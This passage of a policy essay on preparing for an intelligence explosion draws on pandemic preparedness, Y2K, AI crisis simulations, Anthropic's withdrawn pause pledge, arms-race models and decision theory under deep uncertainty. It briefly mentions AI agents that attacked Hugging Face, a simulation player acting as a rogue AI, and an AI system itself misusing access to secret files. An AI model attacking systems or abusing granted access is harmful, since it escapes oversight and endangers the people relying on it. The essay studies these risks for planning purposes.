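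His most systematic evidence of harm came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who assigned points to life events, such as 100 for the death of a spouse, 50 for marriage and 12 for Christmas. Rahe and his colleagues scored more than 2,500 American sailors before they went to sea, and those with more points tended to fall ill more often. But the correlation they published in 1970 was only about 0.12, so the scores accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in illness. The scale also measured upheavals in private life, such as bereavement, which are not much like the arrival of a new technology.

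The evidence that anticipation helps was weaker. Toffler pointed out that drivers, pilots and cellists perform better when they know what comes next, but they have all practised the task many times. A 1964 experiment is more convincing. Lawrence Egbert and colleagues told about half of a group of 97 patients what pain to expect after abdominal surgery, and taught them how to relax and move to reduce it. These patients needed about half as much narcotic medication as the others and went home almost three days earlier. But their doctors knew what was coming and could tell them what to do about it, and nobody can yet give such clear instructions for an intelligence explosion.

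### Saving time at the crucial moment

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a narrower claim than Toffler's. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to understand the explosion and its challenges in advance so that they have less to learn when decisions arise. This could work even if most of the public never hears of the idea.

How much time advance knowledge saves depends on what causes the delay. If a government needs four weeks to understand a problem, two to choose a response and four to carry it out, fully understanding the problem beforehand cuts the total from ten weeks to six. Shortening the remaining six weeks requires other preparation, such as draft laws and trained staff.

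Research on vaccines suggests that earlier work can save time in an emergency even if nobody foresaw that emergency. Moderna could design its Covid-19 vaccine within days partly because scientists had already learned how to stabilise the spike protein of the coronavirus that causes MERS, a related disease. What they had learned also applied to the new virus.

Politicians' understanding of AI probably doesn't last as long. A minister who learns about AI in 2026 may be out of office by 2028, so it could be more useful to brief the permanent officials who will advise her successor. The officials' knowledge needs updating too. Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were mostly chat programs when it wrote its safety policy in September 2023, whereas they now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

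### What happened to the countries that looked ready for a pandemic

Pandemic preparedness is the closest case that researchers have measured across many countries. In October 2019, three organisations led by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their laboratories, disease surveillance, emergency plans and other capacities. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second with 77.9. Both then had more Covid-19 deaths per person than most rich countries.

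Early studies concluded that the index was a poor guide. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it didn't predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, handled the first months of the pandemic. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths, but it did find lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another.

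Ledesma and colleagues (2023) thought such comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries, which tend to have older populations and to record more of their deaths. Suppose a virus infects all ages equally, and kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of the rest. If 20% of a country's people are over 65, about 1.1% of those infected die. If only 4% are, about 0.3% die. The older country's death rate is more than three times as high, even though both countries treat their patients equally well.

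To correct for this, Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, which count deaths above the normal level whether or not a doctor diagnosed Covid-19. With these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, so they had an interest in defending it, but both corrections are reasonable. The result suggests that preparedness helps on average, although the United States still did much worse than its first place in the index would suggest.

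The American government had rehearsed for something similar. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise for federal and state officials about a flu that starts in China, infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. According to *The New York Times*, which published the findings in March 2020, a draft report from October 2019 described confusion over who was in charge, too little money, and shortages of protective equipment that American factories couldn't fill.

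The first confirmed American case of Covid-19 came only three months after that draft, too soon for anyone to have built factories. But officials had known about some of the problems for much longer. They had handed out tens of millions of N95 masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, and successive governments failed to replace most of them, even though they knew about the threat and knew what to buy.

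The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. It also described how preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which the government treated as more urgent, had taken staff away from pandemic work.

South Korea did better against Covid-19, having had an outbreak of MERS that killed 38 people in 2015. That outbreak frightened the public and embarrassed the government, which afterwards changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, according to Reuters, the country's disease experts practised responding to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 test kit in early February 2020. The experience of MERS seems to have helped South Korea more than high scores helped other countries,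 although one example isn't proof.

If AI follows the same pattern, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may improve preparedness more than a dozen reports would. But governments had past pandemics to learn from and still let their stockpiles run down. No government has dealt with an intelligence explosion, so it would be optimistic to expect warnings alone to prepare them better for one.

### The Year 2000 problem

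The Year 2000 problem is a case where people acted on a warning before the damage happened. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer had warned about this in the 1970s, with little effect. Large repair efforts started only in the 1990s, and the US Department of Commerce put the American cost at about $100 billion.

Few serious failures followed. Because of a computer error in Sheffield, more than 150 pregnant women received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, and an American ground station temporarily could not process images from spy satellites. But banks, power grids and telephone networks kept working.

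Successful preparation can look like an overreaction, and some people concluded that the danger of the Y2K bug had been exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had few problems. This is a good argument that some of the money was wasted, but it doesn't show that all the repairs were unnecessary. Small firms often used software that larger companies had already paid to fix, and countries with fewer computers had less to go wrong.

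The case also had advantages that an intelligence explosion lacks.

| | Covid-19 | Year 2000 problem | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it would arrive | Unknown | Known exactly | Unknown, and hard to recognise |
| What would go wrong | Known in outline | Known in detail | Partly known |
| How to test a remedy beforehand | Exercises and earlier outbreaks | Set a computer's clock forward | Exercises and experiments on weaker systems |
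| Who gains from ignoring it | Almost nobody for long | Nobody | Companies and states that want to get ahead |

The last row matters most. A bank that left its programs alone in 1999 would have damaged its own business, whereas an AI company that skips a safeguard may gain customers while other people carry most of the risk. Some tasks resemble the Year 2000 problem, though. For example, a hospital can list its old software and set a date for replacing it without knowing when or whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

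### What crisis exercises have found

Several groups have tried to give officials and researchers practice before a real AI crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 runs over four years of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about how AI might develop. The players act for governments and AI companies, and decide what to develop and whether to cooperate.

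In the games, races between players often made the situation unstable. International agreements appeared repeatedly but were hard to keep, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base these conclusions on the experience of the people who ran the games, who also designed the rules and chose which developments were possible. The games can therefore reveal problems that players hadn't considered, but they can't show how likely those problems are.

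The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs exercises in which participants play parts such as the American president, the head of an AI company and the AI systems themselves. The group drew on about 25 of these exercises when writing the scenario. This helped it find moves it might have missed, but it also means the exercises aren't independent evidence that the scenario is realistic.

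Taking part in a crisis simulation can still change someone's mind. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played a rogue AI in one and afterwards wrote "A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk" (2025). He already worked on AI safety, so his reaction is weak evidence of how a sceptical minister would respond.

The research organisation RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI" on a platform named Infinite Potential. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, explain that each scenario presents an acute crisis that is also a sign of a larger change to come. Participants play senior American officials at a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, with someone playing the National Security Advisor leading the discussion. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year,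 with over 1,400 player hours. Sessions last two hours, so they averaged about 13 players each. RAND now says it has run hundreds of these simulations.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that after a scenario called Robot Insurgency, participants mostly wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and outlines capabilities and playbooks that a government could develop now, including better disease surveillance and ways to monitor the spread of dangerous AI capabilities.

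A playbook is more useful than general concern because it gives people something to do. But two hours of discussion can't test whether a government would pay for the capabilities, or whether tired officials would follow the playbook in the third week of a crisis. People also tend to ask for whatever they lacked in the scenario they just played. A better test would train half of the teams, then give them all a new crisis scenario and compare their decisions. Even if the trained teams did better, a government might not act on what its officials had learned, as Crimson Contagion showed.

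### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Writing a plan in advance is supposed to make it easier to follow under pressure. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help substantially with biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

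In February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. The company gave several reasons:

- It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
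- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cited a RAND report which concluded that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also cites an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

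Ambiguous thresholds are a real problem, but Anthropic could have treated doubtful cases as dangerous, as it says it did when it introduced its current safeguards. The impossibility of the strictest safeguards is a weak reason for dropping the pledge, because the pledge required a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The argument from competition is stronger. If one company stops and its rivals continue, the world may be hardly any safer, and the company loses the influence it wanted to use. But people could already see this in 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped governments would be coordinating by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, but its policy included no good plan for what to do if they weren't.

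People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company has replaced firm barriers with its own judgement about whether the benefits of a release outweigh the risks.

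The old policy led Anthropic to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy. Anthropic kept the parts it could carry out, but withdrew the most demanding part before having to use it.

The new policy has public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but is not bound to meet. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That is encouraging, but the goal didn't require Anthropic to delay a model.

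Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training a model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

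Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down without a pledge, at least for a few weeks. But Anthropic chose the timing and length, so nobody outside the company could have relied on the delay when making their own plans. A government that wants to count on a pause needs a commitment that someone other than the company can enforce. Even that may not be enough, because enforceable rules can be postponed, as Europe's AI rules were.

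### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A plan also depends on the people meant to carry it out. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company reportedly described the change as part of a "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

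OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team. It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget, which had repeated the claim, apologised for the inaccuracy in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

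In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) describes a dispute over a *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper had not withdrawn when she updated her account. Both sides seem to agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had a complete overview, but she published it before OpenAI named the executive these staff all report to.

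This is poor evidence that OpenAI abandoned its preparations. Specialists may do better work when they sit with the engineers whose models they assess. But an intelligence explosion could raise the risks in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement at the same time, and someone would then need enough time and authority to weigh them together. An organisation chart doesn't show whether Jain has both. It would be more informative to know whether she has ever delayed a release against the wishes of the people selling it.

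### Whether awareness starts a race

Knowing what is coming might also make people increase the danger. If leaders believe that whoever gets through an intelligence explosion first will dominate everyone else, they have a reason to hurry.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, shows how this can happen. He argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027, and that automating AI research could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories against spies, stay ahead of China and eventually run a government project to build superintelligence. Safety was part of his argument, because he thought a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to be careful.

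But a Chinese official can read the same essay. If he finds it convincing, he will want China to catch up, and the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution will shrink. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a simplified version of this problem. Each team's score is its ability minus the effort it puts into safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. In this model, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut its precautions than a team that doesn't know its position.

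Their result concerns knowledge of who is ahead, but knowledge of the danger itself can have the opposite effect. If a government thinks the winner of a race would probably lose control of its own AI, winning becomes less attractive. A warning about an intelligence explosion usually conveys both the value of winning and the danger of losing control, and leaders may hear only the first.

Another possible response is to attack. Chan and colleagues note that a state might use an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which could tempt its rivals to strike first or threaten to. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. But they think fear of sabotage could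 keep every state from trying, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This kind of deterrence depends on states seeing what their rivals are doing. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is fairly obvious, but an intelligence explosion could begin without anyone outside the company noticing. A state may strike too late if it waits for proof, or bomb an ordinary data centre if it acts on suspicion. Better monitoring would make both mistakes less likely, although the model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that it could also make a close race more dangerous.

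The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the worry about races. Leo Szilard, who had foreseen nuclear weapons, pressed for American research largely because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators had evidence that the German programme was nowhere near a weapon. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience once the original reason for the work was gone.

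None of this justifies silence. The heads of the leading AI companies and senior officials in Washington and Beijing already know that AI may bring military and economic advantages, so keeping quiet would mostly leave out the people who might restrain them, such as legislators and voters. Shared awareness can also produce cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes an American agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He also rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

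The content of a briefing therefore matters as much as the number of people who hear it. A briefing that describes only what the winner would gain could easily do more harm than good. One that also explains how the winner might lose control, and gives the minister a specific proposal to make to the other side, is more likely to lead to preparations that don't provoke a rival.

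## Planning without a precise forecast

Even a well-briefed minister has to choose between measures without knowing whether an intelligence explosion will come, how long it would last or what it would bring. The usual method is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and pick the plan that does best on average. But for an intelligence explosion, experts disagree widely about the probabilities, and nobody can list all the outcomes.

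### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put numbers on the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Casino managers face risk because they know the odds at roulette. They can work out fairly accurately what a wheel will earn in a year, even though they can't predict the next spin.

Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities or the model they need to compare plans. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), adds that people may also disagree about how good or bad each outcome would be. An intelligence explosion involves all of these disagreements. Economists don't know whether a shortage of computing power would stop the software feedback loop, and their estimates of the returns to research effort differ widely. Two people who agreed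 on every forecast might still disagree about whether a comfortable life under permanent supervision by machines would be a success or a disaster.

Unawareness means being unable even to list some of the possible outcomes. Planners can list a two-month takeoff and argue about its probability, but a banker in 1925 listing the threats to his bank could not have included computer viruses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that technologies nobody has yet imagined might make up most of what an explosion brings.

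An intelligence explosion involves both deep uncertainty and unawareness, along with some ordinary risks, such as a flu pandemic that strikes during the takeoff. Averages work well for risk. People have developed methods for deep uncertainty that don't need agreed probabilities, but nobody has a complete method for unawareness.

### How robust decision making works

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmission, and another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Lempert and colleagues point out that nobody in 1893 could tell which commentators to believe. They argue that any single picture of the distant future is almost certainly wrong, but that a varied collection may include one close enough to be useful. Planners can look for robust actions, meaning ones they could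 take today that would turn out acceptably in most of the collection, instead of asking what will happen.

Their method, robust decision making, goes roughly as follows:

1. The planners list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the standards by which different people would judge the results, and the ways in which all of these might be connected.
2. A computer runs each plan through many futures, from hundreds to millions.
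3. For each plan in each future, the computer calculates the regret, which is the gap between that plan's result and the best result that any plan on the list would have achieved in the same future.
4. The planners take the most promising plan and search for futures in which it fails.
5. They revise the plan to deal with those failures and run everything again.
6. When they can't improve the plan any further, they work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

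Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution in the 21st century. One promising plan set a ten-year target for pollution and kept to it whatever the cost. A computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the plan wrecked their economies. The revised plan, called Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it if the yearly cost exceeded 1% of national income.

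Safety Valve did much better, but still had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, unchecked pollution led to waves of epidemics. Lempert and colleagues calculated how probable the 51 futures would have to be before people should switch to the best rival plan, rather than asking experts how probable they were. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which gives the 51 a combined probability of almost 19%. Someone still has to judge whether 19% is too high, but this is far easier than estimating thousands of separate probabilities.

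They also asked RAND experts to invent surprises that might make the plan fail. The experts suggested an unforeseen technology, a global epidemic, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and cared about nothing familiar to us. Safety Valve survived all three, although the technology surprise cut the required ratio from ten to about five. Lempert and colleagues admit that with more time the experts would undoubtedly have found a worse surprise. They think the main danger in their method is considering too narrow a range of futures, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one.

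### Three plans and three futures

An invented example shows how the choice of method can change which plan a government picks. The government is considering three plans for an intelligence explosion. Under Wait, it does nothing until one begins. Under Draft, it writes laws and emergency plans now and activates them if an explosion starts. Under Build, it puts safeguards into operation now, including an office that can shut down any data centre within minutes. The table gives the loss under each plan, with the regret in brackets.

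| Plan | No explosion | Two-year takeoff | Two-month takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 80 (55) | 100 (55) | 55 |
| Draft | 5 (5) | 25 (0) | 75 (30) | 30 |
| Build | 25 (25) | 35 (10) | 45 (0) | 25 |

A government that trusts a forecast of a two-year takeoff should choose Draft, and one that trusts a forecast of no explosion should choose Wait. A government that trusts no forecast might choose Build, the plan with the smallest worst-case regret.

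This rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage described in 1950, ignores probabilities. Build costs 20 more than Draft if no explosion comes and 10 more in a two-year takeoff, but it saves 30 in a two-month takeoff. Even if an explosion is certain, Build does better on average only if the chance of a two-month takeoff is above 25%. If the only alternative to a two-month takeoff is no explosion, that chance has to be above 40%. The growth models discussed earlier give little reason to think a two-month takeoff is that likely, so most people who accept them should prefer Draft.

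Savage knew that his rule could give too much weight to improbable disasters. Its result also depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a crash programme designed only for a two-year takeoff, with losses of 60, 0 and 100. Nobody using the rule would choose it, because its largest regret is 60. But it sets a new lowest loss for a two-year takeoff, which raises Build's largest regret to 35 while Draft's stays at 30, so Draft is now the better plan under the rule. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid such results by looking at regret across many futures, not just the worst case, and showing people where a plan fails.

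Leaving a possible future out of the table can do more damage. Suppose no explosion comes, but a president uses the shutdown office to silence his opponents and stay in power. The losses are 10 under Wait, 20 under Draft and 75 under Build. Wait still has a loss because such a president would do some harm anyway. Build's regret in this future is 65, so its largest regret, which was the smallest of the three original plans, is now the biggest. Draft becomes the best choice, even though none of the numbers already in the table have changed.

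The government could then revise Build, as the method recommends, but only because someone had thought of the president. It might require a judge to approve any shutdown within a day, and let the office's powers lapse after two years unless the legislature renews them. If the losses are then 27, 37, 48 and 30 in the four futures, the largest regret is 27, and the revised plan beats Draft.

### Why waiting for certainty fails

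Faced with this much uncertainty, many governments would default to Wait without deciding to. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) observe that when the usual methods fail because of uncertainty, people often do nothing or make the long-term outlook worse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a government that waits until it is certain of an intelligence explosion will be too late to prepare for it. They compare this to buying home insurance after smoke starts coming under the kitchen door. They think an explosion this century is more likely than not, but their argument doesn't depend on that estimate, because they also think much of the preparation costs little if no explosion happens.

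The comparison with insurance makes the case for preparing look somewhat stronger than it is. Insurers have records of millions of house fires, so a homeowner can tell whether the premium is reasonable, but nobody has a record of intelligence explosions. The argument would also support insurance against an alien invasion, so it needs some reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously, which the evidence on automated AI research provides.

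The argument does show that people shouldn't demand certainty, but they may still have good reason to wait for better evidence if it will arrive in time to use. Suppose AI companies will publish good data on the returns to research effort in a year. A government can safely wait for the data before it activates a law that is already drafted and needs only two months to take effect. But it can't wait to start a programme that takes four years to train specialists, unless it is willing to have them a year later. So the time a measure takes to prepare matters more than how confident anyone is about the date of the explosion.

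### Measures that don't depend on a date

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend two kinds of measures for people who can't foresee the challenges of an intelligence explosion. Some improve decisions in many areas, and others have a narrower aim but seem useful in many futures. Chan and colleagues propose several measures of both kinds but don't estimate their costs. The table gives rough costs for six measures.

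| Measure | What it assumes about speed | Cost if no explosion comes |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for reasoning and forecasting | People have at least hours to consult them | Low, because people would use them anyway |
| Secure access to advanced AI for officials | Officials have access and training before the takeoff starts | Security checks and training |
| Emergency plans | Someone has days or weeks to activate them | Staff time, including regular updates |
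| Legal limits on government use of AI | Very little if developers build them in, months if courts must enforce them | Some slower public services |
| Medical countermeasures | Factories and stockpiles are ready before the first attack | High, but they also help in natural outbreaks |
| If-then commitments | Tests give an answer before the next dangerous ability arrives | Designing and running the tests |

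The reasoning tools MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind include assistants that check claims during a conversation, automated forecasters, and tutors that keep politicians informed. There is some evidence that such tools can work. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a system this persuasive can probably also convince people of false claims, so users need a way to tell which tools deserve trust. One way is to record a tool's forecasts and check them later. This takes time, so it has to start well before anyone relies on the tool in a crisis.

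Government access to AI is a more ordinary problem. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants who worked on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments could change their purchasing rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train staff now, which would also speed up ordinary government work. The main danger is that giving an AI system access to secret files creates another way for spies, or the system itself, to do harm. Governments should therefore settle security arrangements before they give staff access.

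Emergency plans may be the cheapest measure on the list. Chan and colleagues want separate plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI. Most of the work is deciding who is in charge and what powers they have. But the plans go out of date quickly, and officials might spend half of a two-month takeoff working out which one applies. A plan for very fast takeoffs would need some steps that start automatically, which have a greater downside because they will sometimes start by mistake.

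Legal limits are meant to stop a government from using AI to escape the checks on its power. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, publishing the specifications for how government systems should behave, and buying AI tools that help one branch of government check another. They also want citizens to have AI systems that help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

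Some of the hardest work here is legal rather than technical. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system instructed to obey both the American Constitution and the president. Developers would have to decide how sure the system must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Lawyers can safely spend years debating this now, but during an explosion the system might have to answer within seconds. If developers get the answer wrong, the system might obey an illegal order or refuse a lawful one in an emergency.

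Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs against biological weapons, are much more expensive because factories need staff and medicines expire. But they could also protect against a natural pandemic, which could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. Suppose protection against natural outbreaks is worth 70% of what a stockpile costs. The expected benefit in an intelligence explosion then has to cover only the other 30%. In the earlier test of whether a measure is worthwhile, this means subtracting the everyday benefits from the cost, C, before comparing it with the expected saving. AI tools for officials might pass the test even if the chance of an explosion is zero.

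### Commitments that bind only after a tripwire

If-then commitments, like those in Anthropic's original safety policy, require action only once some condition, called a tripwire, is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that until then, such a commitment doesn't have to slow AI down, and the only burden is designing and running tests for the condition.

This makes if-then commitments well suited to deep uncertainty, because people can sign the same one without agreeing on how likely an explosion is. It can attract both someone who thinks an explosion is near and hopes to stop something terrible, and someone who thinks the idea is nonsense and expects never to have to act on the commitment.

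But if the sceptic is wrong, the whole burden of the commitment falls at once, when the pressure to avoid it is greatest. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before having to act on it. Adding a safety valve, as Lempert and colleagues did for pollution, would make a commitment easier to sign, but the commitment would then stop applying when stopping is burdensome, and those may well be the most dangerous cases.

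People must also be able to check the condition in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest international limits on claiming resources in space, which could take effect once an intelligence explosion begins or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Statisticians could measure the size of the space economy reasonably well, but people could argue for months about whether an intelligence explosion had started. Anthropic's slow laboratory studies caused a similar problem.

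### Whether anyone can know that a measure helps

All of this assumes that we can tell which measures make things better. Some philosophers doubt that we can, at least for effects over the very long run, and their objection would apply even to a slow explosion.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people, who then delay others by a few seconds. Some of those others were going to conceive a child that day, and even so short a delay is enough to produce a different child. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then a consequence of helping the old lady. These effects are far larger than the benefit to her, and nobody can foresee them.

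An action's good and bad effects usually don't cancel out. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total ends up about 80 units from zero on average. So we can't know which of two actions will actually have better consequences.

Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless for decisions. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think either more likely. So the unforeseeable effects make no difference to which action we should expect to be better. Her argument relies on the principle that possibilities are equally likely when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. That principle can give contradictory answers, as in Scott Alexander's example of the alien starship. Greaves argues that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose, but *The Cluelessness Objection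 Revisited* concludes that even these simple cases are more troubling than she believes.

The worse kind, which she calls complex cluelessness, arises when people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them against each other. General preparation for an intelligence explosion can easily be like this. If a government gives its officials excellent AI advisers, they might help it contain an outbreak or avoid a war. But the next president might want to stay in power forever, and the same advisers could help him identify his opponents and plan his moves. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

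Suppose the advisers cut the chance of a permanent disaster from bad decisions by one percentage point but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.2 to 3 points, a range nobody can narrow. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the net effect is somewhere between a gain of 0.8 points and a loss of 2. The government doesn't know whether the measure helps or harms, and it can't assume that the possibilities cancel out, because they aren't symmetrical.

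DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Even a good list of ranges leaves out futures nobody has conceived of, and he thinks our intuitions can't account for these precisely enough to rank one strategy above another. In the table, adding one unlisted future turned the best plan into the worst, and a fifth future could reverse the result again. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do what is best for everyone, counting all consequences equally, should suspend judgement about which strategy would achieve that. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* applies the same doubts to measures against human extinction, which don't seem robust enough either, partly because of their possible effects on animals.

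The objection applies to impartial altruists, and most officials have narrower responsibilities. A health minister is responsible for the people of one country over perhaps the next 20 years, and can be fairly confident that a stock of effective antiviral drugs would save some of them in an outbreak. She doesn't need to know how the drugs will affect people in the year 3000. The objection is much more serious for people who want to prepare because an explosion could shape the whole future of civilisation, and that reason is a large part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case.

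### Replies to cluelessness

In "Tough Enough?" (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine the approach of Lempert and colleagues. They look to decision theory and voting theory for support for robust satisficing, a rule that recommends a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. A planner can treat each future as a voter who approves of every plan that turns out acceptably there, then choose a plan with broad approval. This gives people a way to act when they can't calculate which plan is best on average.

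Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously the worry that the rule seems sensible only because we tacitly assume probabilities, for instance when we decide which futures to count. They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the most robust plan. Using the rule as a reply to cluelessness means accepting that we may be unable to identify the best action. The rule also doesn't help much with unawareness, because futures that nobody has listed aren't counted.

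Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deal with that problem more directly in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). They accept that people can't control what they are unaware of, and that new possibilities take them by surprise. But people do seem to learn which situations tend to produce surprises. A chemist working with an entirely new class of compounds should expect more of them than one repeating a standard test. A planner can therefore add "something else" to her list of possibilities, and keep more money and staff in reserve when that entry seems important, as it clearly does for an intelligence explosion. However, expecting a surprise doesn't tell her which plan it will favour. Keeping options open is often wise, but those options would also be available to a future dictator.

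DiGiovanni restated his argument in *Cluelessness* (2026) and asked for criticism, and several people replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* grants that possibilities we are unaware of might overturn our conclusions. It argues that we should still begin with the reasons for and against particular actions rather than estimating their effect on the welfare of everyone who will ever live. We still expect the sun to rise, even though a physical catastrophe nobody has thought of might prevent it. This is a good reply for antiviral drugs, because we know how they help and have no comparable reason to expect harm. It is less helpful for the AI advisers, because we can name a specific danger.

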